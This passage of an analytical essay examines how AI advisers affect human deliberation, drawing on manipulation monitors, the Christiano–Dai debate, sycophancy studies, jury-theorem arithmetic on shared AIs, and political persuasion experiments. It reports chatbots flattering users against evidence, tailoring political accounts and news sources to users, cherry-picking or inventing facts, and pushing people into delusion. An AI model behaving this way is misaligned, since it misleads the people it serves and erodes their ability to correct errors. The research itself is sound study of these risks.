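This counts against Christiano's claim that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it, at least for the systems in this test. It doesn't refute the claim, because the classifier had to name tactics and motives, whereas his filter would predict where a message was likely to lead its reader, and the two tasks may differ greatly in difficulty. The experiment also didn't test how much the labels would harm an honest adviser, because every participant talked to a manipulative one. By the end, after everyone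 had learned about the manipulation, belief that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart had fallen further among people who saw the labels than among those who didn't, which is a small sign that distrust can spread.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that is separate from the chatbot and has no access to its plans. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Brief warnings at the moment of steering cut the rate at which people followed the chatbot's recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Versions that briefed people beforehand or made them type a response had no clear effect.

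Yet 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation themselves. People who rely on such warnings cannot easily tell when the monitor is wrong, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate content. Such a filter protects people but leaves them dependent on it. This supports the argument's third premise, that people will lose the means to notice and correct errors.

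Teaching people to recognise manipulation might avoid that dependence. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which a briefing on common persuasion tactics helped people judge claims that were new to them, without lowering their belief in true ones. Protecting people from manipulation therefore doesn't always harm honest speakers. But the briefing drew on claims that fact-checkers had been able to settle, which is where Christiano's case was already strongest. The experiment gives little reason to think a briefing would help people judge a moral argument that no fact-checker could settle.

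The persuasion experiments suggest another defence that doesn't require judging honesty, which is for a filter to limit everyone to human length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AIs' advantage came mainly from volume. The AIs sent replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When an AI had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limit would still leave an attacker as persuasive as a champion debater, and it would slow down an honest adviser with many relevant facts. But it would not treat an unusual conclusion as suspicious, and it could be much easier to build than a detector of bad philosophy.

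### Letting AIs compete while people think

Christiano proposes more broadly to decouple deliberation from competition. Competition, through activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to rely on whichever AI is available first. Deliberation should instead let them adopt views they really believe and rely on an AI only when they trust its judgement more than their own.

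Pausing competition would give people time to work out what they want, but rivals would have to stop arming and halt any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage. Decoupling instead lets competition continue but with as little effect as possible on what people conclude. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an AI that earns money, keeps them safe and bargains on their behalf. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob think, talk and change at their own pace. When they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the resources the AIs have gathered.

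Under this arrangement, people would give AIs a great deal of trust and many of their decisions. The AIs would handle the struggle for money and security, while people would still decide what the money and security were for. This would work only if the AIs were aligned. If Alice's AI had aims of its own, she would end up competing with it as well.

Even with aligned AIs, persuasion would blur the separation. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other and settle their differences, but either could use a conversation to mislead the other. They could think separately for a long time and then meet again, but by then either might have decided to treat the other as an enemy, and it would be hard to prove they hadn't. One commenter worried that small communities whose members trusted one another could still think well, but that mutual distrust between them and the rest of the world would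 keep them from sharing their insights. Christiano said he wished he had a better story about how to deliberate well under these conditions.

Competition between AIs could also move much faster than human discussion, so Alice might become far more powerful than Bob before they had agreed on anything. Before either knew who would win, both might gladly have promised to treat the other with respect, but once Alice knows she has won, she has much less reason to promise anything.

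### Whether competition keeps thinking honest

Christiano saw a further danger in his own proposal to decouple deliberation from competition, because competition punishes some bad thinking. A community that reasons badly normally loses ground to communities with more accurate views. If AIs guaranteed its security and its share of resources, it could go on making the same mistakes, and everyone else could only wait for its members to recognise them. He found this a bit scary but still favoured the proposal on balance.

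Dai also objected that human deliberation may have got as far as it did only because of competition. He thought today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match richer rivals. Without the right kind of pressure, he thought, standards could drift as fashions in clothing do, because people hold beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. New technology could also unintentionally disrupt these standards, as he believed cable news and social media already had.

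Christiano saw little evidence that lasting decline of this sort was common. He added that many cases of severe decline involved violence or insecure property, which successful decoupling would remove. Dai agreed that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but said he was watching severe decline happen. He gave examples from both sides of American politics, including people close to him whom he could not talk out of false beliefs about a stolen election.

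Those examples support Dai's argument less than he suggests. The people he describes live in a society full of economic and political competition, and it didn't protect them. Competition is good at correcting errors that hurt the person who makes them. A firm that misjudges the price of pumps loses money, but a voter who believes a false story about an election usually loses nothing and may gain friends. Moral mistakes can even benefit those who make them, and conquest has spread cruel practices as well as careful reasoning.

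The objection still applies to practical questions, where a society that suffered no consequences for being wrong might stop checking whether it was right. Christiano thought people might keep some safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. Careful thinkers could also look for choices that would make them lose in open competition and ask whether they still endorsed those choices. But careless thinkers are the least likely to do this, even though they need it most.

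Dai also asked what would motivate discussion once AIs took over the competition for status and resources. He thought much of what people say is partly an attempt to look clever, loyal or successful. With AIs competing instead, people may have less reason to posture, but also less reason to argue at all.

Dai and Christiano each guessed how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought it was easily more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. Both men's figures are personal guesses with no calculation behind them, so they are weak evidence of the problem's size. *Risks from AI persuasion* guesses that persuasion, as a problem separate from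 alignment, is about a tenth the size of the alignment problem, but suggests that persuasion across society could feature in a quarter of the catastrophes that alignment failures might cause.

Christiano attributed most of the easy losses to lock-in, a state in which values, beliefs or institutions can no longer change. Dai gave the example of people who ask their AIs to protect them from changes in their values when they can't tell whether those changes are corruption or progress. A swimmer who gave his AI that instruction could make the AI's suspicion of new arguments permanent. Christiano was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, though he recognised that this would be paternalistic.

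## Whether AI advice makes people's views more extreme

The filters that Dai and Christiano discussed would block other people's messages to a user. An AI that let every message through could still leave its user closed off to other views by agreeing with whatever he already thinks. Researchers call an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user sycophancy.

If sycophancy has the effect critics fear, it should lead to polarisation, meaning that the views or choices of people who started on different sides move further apart. After consulting their AIs, the swimmer in the imaginary town would be keener on the pool, and a neighbour with a damp cellar would be keener on the flood wall. Today's chatbots clearly flatter people, but the broadest experiment so far on whether this flattery drives people apart suggests the opposite.

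### Flattery after a quarrel

The most direct evidence for the worry comes from personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers. The study also tested models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

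A model can flatter people without agreeing with what they say. If someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the model replies, "You did what was right for you," it flatters them by contradicting them. Earlier tests missed this because they checked whether models would agree with false factual claims.

To test how flattery affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed some participants' conduct and disapproved of others'. Afterwards, those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or mend things. The effects were larger in two experiments with imaginary disputes. In participants' letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice,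 compared with 50% after flattering advice.

People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. They rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Cheng and colleagues suspect this preference has already shaped today's models, because developers train them to satisfy users in the moment.

The experiments compared an AI that took the user's side with one that disapproved. No participants went without advice, and none got neutral advice, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that the side an adviser takes matters a lot, but not that consulting an ordinary chatbot after a quarrel makes people more stubborn than brooding alone or calling a loyal friend.

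### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 such cases. To test whether a person has to reason badly to end up like this, the researchers simulated a user who reasons perfectly, revising her beliefs by exactly the right amount given the evidence and her assumptions about where it came from.

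The town's flood wall can illustrate their model. Suppose the wall has cracked, but the swimmer starts out 50% confident that it is sound. In each round, he tells his AI whether he thinks the wall is sound, and the probability that he says "sound" equals his current confidence. The AI then looks at two reports on the wall, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial AI would pass on one of them at random, but a sycophantic AI passes on whatever best supports what he just said, and may make it up.

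The swimmer assumes his AI is impartial, so each report changes his odds by a factor of 1.5. One misleading report raises his confidence that the wall is sound from 50% to 60%, and another raises it to 69%. Once he has heard 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones, he is over 99% sure the wall is sound when it isn't.

Suppose the AI invents nothing and only chooses which true report to mention. When the swimmer says the wall is sound, the AI can find a misleading report to please him 64% of the time, because it fails only when both reports point to a crack. When he says the wall has cracked, he hears a misleading report only 16% of the time. At the start he says each equally often, so 40% of the reports he hears are misleading, the same as from an impartial AI. But chance soon makes him lean one way. If he leans toward "sound", he says it more often and hears a larger share of misleading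 reports. Once he is more than about 71% confident that the wall is sound, most of the reports he hears support his mistake, which tends to make him more confident still. He reaches that point when the misleading reports he has heard outnumber the accurate ones by three.

An AI that flatters only some of the time is less dangerous. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models give sycophantic replies 50% to 70% of the time. If an AI gives such replies 60% of the time, the tipping point in this example rises from 71% to about 85%.

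The AI in the model isn't trying to convince the swimmer of anything. If the early reports had been accurate, the same flattery would have moved him towards the truth faster. That is why the simulated users, who all started with the same beliefs, split into two groups, one sure of the truth and the other sure of the falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users became 99% sure of the falsehood when the AI was impartial, but half did when it always flattered them and could invent facts. Restricting the AI to true statements lowered this rate, though it stayed above the rate for the impartial AI. Warning users also helped, because they kept a running estimate of how sycophantic the AI was and discounted its replies accordingly. They could detect heavy flattery this way, but moderate flattery still misled them more often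 than an impartial AI did. A flattering AI limited to true statements misled warned users more often than one that could invent facts, because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

The simulation shows what could happen, not how often it does. It also leaves out most of what protects people in practice, since the simulated swimmer never walks past the wall or talks to his neighbour. In Nguyen's terms he is in an epistemic bubble, and one look at the crack might be enough to burst it. The result is most worrying for people who have stopped checking with anyone else, as Torres did when he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

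### Different politics for different users

*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, tested whether chatbots describe politics differently to users with different leanings. The users were language models playing political characters. They discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it.

The chatbot moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of the conversations. Both chatbots also expressed more or less confidence in the same facts depending on who seemed to be asking. This tailoring appeared early in conversations and was strongest for characters with extreme views, whom the chatbots sometimes encouraged to act on those views.

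The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different characters. This may matter more than the agreement, because it affects where a user looks next. A swimmer whose AI sends him only to the pool campaign's newsletter is less likely to hear about the crack. On its own, though, this would create a bubble, not an echo chamber. Because no human took part in these conversations, the audit is evidence about what chatbots say but not about what people believe afterwards.

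### Choices that moved closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured how AI advice affected people and included a group that got none. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study. These included sharing $3 with a stranger, choosing between stocks and savings, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Many of the decisions involved real money.

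For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either chose straight away or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT. In some of these conversations, the chatbot was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

Even without that instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet the two sides' choices moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary). People who leaned towards a high number lowered their choices a little, and people who leaned towards a low number raised theirs by about as much.

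| Before the final choice | Share of the AI's arguments that favoured the user's leaning | Gap between the two sides, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The more sycophantic version barely narrowed it, and the small difference from having no conversation could easily be due to chance. Sycophancy did push people apart, as critics expect, but even strong sycophancy only cancelled the moderating effect. The pattern was similar for moral and non-moral decisions, and for questions with and without a right answer. The ordinary chatbot seemed to widen the gap on only one task, deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee.

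Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. Only six correctly predicted both that it would bring choices together and that flattery would work against this effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot supplies useful information along with the flattery. Someone who leans towards giving the stranger a large share has probably already thought of the reasons for generosity. A reason to keep the money is more likely to be new to her, so one objection can sway her more than two endorsements. A little flattery may make the objection easier to accept. Users may also discount the praise, as an employer discounts top marks from a school that gives them to everyone.

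Some of their evidence supports this well. On questions with a right answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors. The more flattering version moderated people's views less, when it should have moderated them more if people were recoiling from obvious flattery. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result either, since what the chatbot said made a difference and the effect was no larger in tasks that people spent longer on.

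Conlon and Schwardmann also infer that participants learned something because they became more certain that they had chosen well. This evidence is weaker, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further while apparently doing less for accuracy, so we would also expect certainty to rise if people had merely enjoyed being agreed with.

Participants in this experiment had also formed their leanings only minutes earlier. They had little invested in how two strangers in a typing contest split the prize, much less than someone who has fallen out with her sister has invested in having been right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have a stronger effect where identity or pride is at stake, and they cite work by Cheng and colleagues as a hint of this. They also describe an experiment on four divisive political issues in which standard chatbots had no effect on people's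 attitudes, although versions built to flatter or to challenge sometimes did.

### Compared with talking to other people

The town's budget is a political question, and the results on political questions are less encouraging. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared AI conversations with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers bring together a random sample of citizens and ask for their opinions before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other.

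Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans, about three quarters of whom discussed some of the proposals with one of six leading models. The rest talked to a model about travel.

Opinion on a proposal tended to shift in the same direction after people discussed it with an AI as it did in the polls, where people discussed it with fellow citizens. The travel group showed no such pattern. The similarity between the AI conversations and the polls is hard to explain if the chatbots only repeated their users' views.

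In the polls, the average distance between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the AI conversations, it grew by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, which was not significantly more than among people who had talked about travel.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, because a chatbot is less likely to disagree with a user than a citizen from the other party is. They did not test this. The polls also provided briefing papers and experts, and they were held years earlier with different people, so comparing them with the AI conversations can't show exactly what those conversations lacked.

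Even so, it shows that the effect of AI conversations depends on what they replace. Talking to an AI did not drive the parties further apart than not discussing a proposal at all, but it also did not bring them together as a well-run discussion among citizens can. By this measure, a town would lose nothing by introducing AI conversations where there had been no discussion, but it might lose something by replacing a good public meeting with them.

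Neither experiment found that ordinary chatbots push people's views further apart, which counts against the argument's second premise for today's short conversations. The premise is most plausible when people want to hear that they behaved well, but the evidence for those cases includes no comparison with people who had no AI.

### Whether chatbots pull people towards the experts

Some writers think AI will make people's views less extreme. The central claim of the philosopher Dan Williams's March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, is that social media moved power from experts and established gatekeepers to the wider public, while chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to Hvylya, Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's idea that chatbots bring people's pictures of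 reality closer together, reversing the effect of social media.

Later that month the Financial Times published an analysis by its columnist John Burn-Murdoch that seemed to confirm this. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to test how the most popular chatbots steer political conversations. He found that all of them nudged people away from the extremes and towards moderate positions closer to those of experts. The direction varied between chatbots, and Grok, for example, drew conversations towards the centre-right.

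UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable at best by the standards of social science. The data are one reason for caution. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a general survey of Americans rather than an experiment on people who had talked to chatbots. The survey can show what people believe, and tests of chatbots can show which views they push people towards, but neither can show what a particular person will believe after talking to one.

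Burn-Murdoch's finding and the tailoring described in *AI Pandering* could both be true. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 the swimmer's support for the pool is 90 and his neighbour's is 10. His AI argues for 70 and hers for 30. The AIs are pandering, because they give the two residents different accounts of the same budget, but they are also moderating, because each account is milder than that resident's own view. They would be polarising only if they argued for more extreme positions, such as 95 and 5, or if the residents noticed only the points on which the AI agreed with them.

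Chatbots could also moderate people's views on average while severely harming a few. Chandra and colleagues quote a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. If chatbots made almost everyone slightly more reasonable but drove a million people into delusion, Williams would be right about public opinion, and families like Torres's would still have good reason to fear the technology. A separate worry is that, if Williams is right, everyone might drift towards the same opinions.

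In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel, Northwestern University psychologists who study political division, respond to the Financial Times article by arguing that the technology matters less than the business model. In their account, social media companies never set out to polarise anyone. They sold advertising, so they designed their products to hold attention, and outrage turned out to hold it. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and within six weeks they were earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year.

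OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel think this misses the point. Even if that is true, a company that earns more when people stay longer will tend to prefer designs that keep them there, and people seldom stay when they are told they are wrong.

They also argue that the encouraging research used chatbots that researchers had designed to challenge people's views. Some well-known experiments on conspiracy theories did, but Conlon and Schwardmann used a chatbot that imitated an ordinary commercial one.

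Their forecast is harder to assess. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's side, but that sycophancy had not clearly increased since 2024. Their participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred flattery. Both results could hold if people dislike disapproval but don't much want more praise than they already get. Companies would then have a reason to keep models sycophantic, but no strong reason to make them more so.

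But neither team measured how long people would keep talking, which is what advertisers care about. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran their experiment in March 2026, only weeks after the advertisements appeared. If Brady and Finkel are right, the change would come later, through many small design decisions, as it did with social media.

### What years with a personal AI might do

The conversations in these experiments lasted minutes, and most of the researchers measured the effects immediately afterwards. One conversation may have little long-term effect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party or the other. People's hostility to the other side fell when the chatbot defied their expectations, for instance by posing as a supporter of the other party who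 agreed with them. In a follow-up at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone.

People would talk to a personal AI more than once, though. Suppose each weekly talk pushes the swimmer one point towards the pool. If half of the total push wears off between talks, he will level off about two points from where he would otherwise have been. If only a tenth wears off, he will level off about ten points away. The first conversation has the same immediate effect in both cases, so we can't tell which case is true from an experiment that measures only that effect. Good effects could build up too. If the moderation that Conlon and Schwardmann found did so, years of AI advice could make people considerably less extreme.

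In their data, people who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than people who used it less, which is a slight reason for optimism. Perhaps experienced users learn to ignore the AI's praise. But frequent users may have been more open to advice in the first place.

A survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries suggests the opposite. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that people who talked to AI more were more certain of their beliefs, and that AI conversations were nearly three times less likely than social media to make users doubt what they believed. The survey has the same weakness, since people who were already confident may like talking to chatbots more. Greater certainty is also not always a fault, because some of those people may have checked their beliefs and found they were right.

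A chatbot's memory of its user could affect his views more than repetition does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot's only information about the user's opinion was the leaning he had just typed. Companies are now building assistants that draw on past conversations, search histories and social media feeds, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

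The flood-wall example suggests why this might be dangerous. The swimmer's AI flattered whatever he had just said, so when he voiced a doubt, it gave him facts that supported the doubt. This was the main way he could correct a false belief. Suppose the AI instead remembers him as a pool man and always picks the report that suits one. Then 64% of what he hears will be misleading from the first day, whatever he says, and he will tend towards the false belief even if he starts out undecided. Memory could also help him, if the AI used it to remind him that he had been just as sure about the wall last spring and had been wrong. Whether memory harms or helps him depends on how developers train the AI to use it.

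Years of relying on AI could also change how people treat one another. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or stayed balanced. People whose chatbot had opposed them were more likely to change their minds in the discussion. Those whose chatbot had agreed with them used more agreeable language with the other person, which we would not expect if flattery made people intolerant. But the experiment required everyone to talk to a human afterwards, so it could not measure how often people with a pleasant, well-informed chatbot on their phones would skip talking to their neighbours.

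## What changes when most people consult the same few AIs

If residents of the imaginary town stopped asking their neighbours about the flood wall, many of them would ask the same AI. An AI that flattered each user could split the town into many small camps, while one that gave everyone much the same answer would leave the whole town with the same views and mistakes. Neighbours would then be little help in catching an error, because they would have picked it up from the same AI.

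If most people consulted the same few AIs, they would start out in what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble. It would become a single echo chamber if the AIs also taught people to dismiss anyone who disagreed with the AIs.

### How good advice can make a group worse

The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 gives a reason to doubt that sharing an adviser is harmless, even if the adviser is good. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and a large enough majority is almost always right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe such results as the technical core of the argument that democracy tends to reach good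 decisions.

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the flood wall will survive the winter, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, give or take about five. The majority is wrong only if that number falls to 50 or below, so it is right about 98% of the time, far more often than any one resident.

If all 101 residents instead copy an AI that is right 90% of the time, the town is also right 90% of the time. Each resident is right much more often than before, but the town makes five times as many mistakes.

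| Residents who copy the AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 51 or more | 90% |

With 20 copiers, the majority is almost certain to be right whenever the AI is. When the AI is wrong, those 20 votes are wrong too, so 51 of the other 81 residents must answer correctly for the majority to be right. This happens about a third of the time, which raises the majority's overall accuracy to about 93%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Once 51 people copy the AI, its answer always wins.

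A few copiers help, because they act like well-informed voters whom the rest can still overrule. In a very large town, the rest can overrule them as long as fewer than a sixth of residents copy the AI. Above that share, the correct votes among everyone else make up less than half of the total.

Individual residents still have little reason not to copy the AI. Copying makes each of them more likely to vote correctly, whatever the others do, and the loss appears only in the town's combined vote.

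Using several AIs could repair most of the damage, but only if their errors are independent. If residents divided evenly among three such advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 97% of the time. With five, it would be right 99% of the time.

### Voters who already share their mistakes

Real residents were never independent, because they read the same local paper, listen to the same engineer and look at the same wall. In an earlier paper, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

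Suppose instead that the evidence is sound on 80% of the town's questions, and each resident answers those correctly 70% of the time. On the other 20%, everyone sees the same misleading evidence, such as fresh cement over a crack, and each resident is right only 20% of the time. Each resident is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority now gets nearly all the questions with sound evidence right and nearly all the others wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more voters won't help. An AI that is right 90% of the time would do better than this town's majority.

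The theorem therefore doesn't show that a shared AI would make existing towns worse. That depends on how much people's errors already overlap, which will vary by question. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a wall will hold, and perhaps not to whether dry cellars matter more than swimming.

An AI could also spread one error much further than a local newspaper can. Imagine 1,000 towns deciding whether to buy a new type of flood barrier. If each town has an 80% chance of choosing correctly and they make their mistakes separately, about 200 will choose wrongly and can learn from the other 800. If all 1,000 follow one AI that is right 90% of the time, fewer towns will choose wrongly on average. But there is a 10% chance that every town makes the same mistake, with no neighbour that chose correctly to learn from.

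### Whether different AIs give different answers

Consulting several AIs won't help much if they tend to give the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests with no single correct answer from real chatbot conversations, put them to more than 70 models, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. To compare the answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match.

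When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were often nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Most models asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

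Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that these scores exaggerate the uniformity. Two answers to the same request share a topic and probably a style, so a metaphor about time as a river and one about time as a thief can score as quite similar even though their ideas differ. Among pairs of the original study's answers that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The original study found scores above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains after this correction.

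Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers as a baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left out the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

The river still appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also tried rewording prompts on 12 topics to ask for something less obvious. Among answers that the researchers could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the share built on the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

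None of this measures whether models make the same mistakes, which is what matters most for the jury theorem. Two AIs could describe the flood wall in nearly identical words but disagree about whether it will hold, or use quite different words and be wrong for the same reason. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a study of correlated errors in panels of AI judges, entitled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. If advisers' errors were as correlated as those judges' errors, a town that consulted nine advisers would have little more protection than one that consulted two.

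### When models learn from the people they taught

Uniformity could also grow over time. Developers train models partly on what people write, and people increasingly write things they learned from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench false beliefs because people would count the same evidence more than once.

In the town, the loop might begin when the swimmer tells the AI that he thinks the wall is sound. The AI learns from his opinion and passes it on to his neighbours. They take it as independent confirmation and repeat it to the AI, which becomes more confident. When the swimmer next asks about the wall, he gets his own guess back and mistakes it for new evidence.

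In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, whether this unearned confidence fades or grows depends on the number of users, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user's opinion and by the weight each user gives the AI's. With 100 users and weights of 5%, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25. Each trip around the loop passes on only a quarter of the unearned confidence, and the group eventually finds the truth. With weights of 20%, the product is 4, so the unearned confidence quadruples on each trip.

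People in the model keep making new observations at a steady rate, but the echo grows exponentially and soon outweighs them. The group becomes certain of an answer that depends largely on chance errors in its early observations. The tipping point comes when the number of users multiplied by both weights equals 1, as it does with 100 users and weights of 10%.

An AI with millions of users would presumably give each of them much less weight, so the low figure is less alarming than it sounds. The model also assumes that nobody realises the AI has been learning from its users. If the swimmer knew his AI was partly repeating him, he could discount what it told him. Fact-checking would also work against the loop, as would whatever AIs learn from sources other than people's opinions.

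Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process with language models. One hundred artificial people held opinions on four divisive topics from an online debating forum, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an authority that seemed expert but had only read their opinions. Over time, views on every topic clustered near one extreme. However, the same small model played the authority and all 100 people, and nobody received new evidence, so we should expect more agreement in the simulation than among real people.

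The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 real users had with ChatGPT models over a year. If the loop exists, the ideas in people's own messages should become less varied, especially after a new version of the model arrives. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could test.

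They also tracked the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. The loop is one explanation, but new versions might also have changed how people used the chatbot. The mathematics shows that such a loop could trap a society in error, but there is only weak evidence that it has started.

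### Who can steer a shared adviser

Someone could also deliberately make a shared AI mislead the town. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on how far chatbots can shift political opinions when researchers instruct them to.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gathered 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, under typical conditions, moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people an estimated 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the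 effect remained a month later.

Telling chatbots to supply many facts and pieces of evidence made them most persuasive, but also less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of the usual six, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 78% of the time under other instructions, but 62% of the time when told to focus on information. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both studies, told Science News that a chatbot that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

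The *Nature* study tested chatbots that campaigned for real candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, in an experiment with about 2,300 participants two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though all the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. A shared adviser could therefore mislead people in one political direction without anyone planning it.

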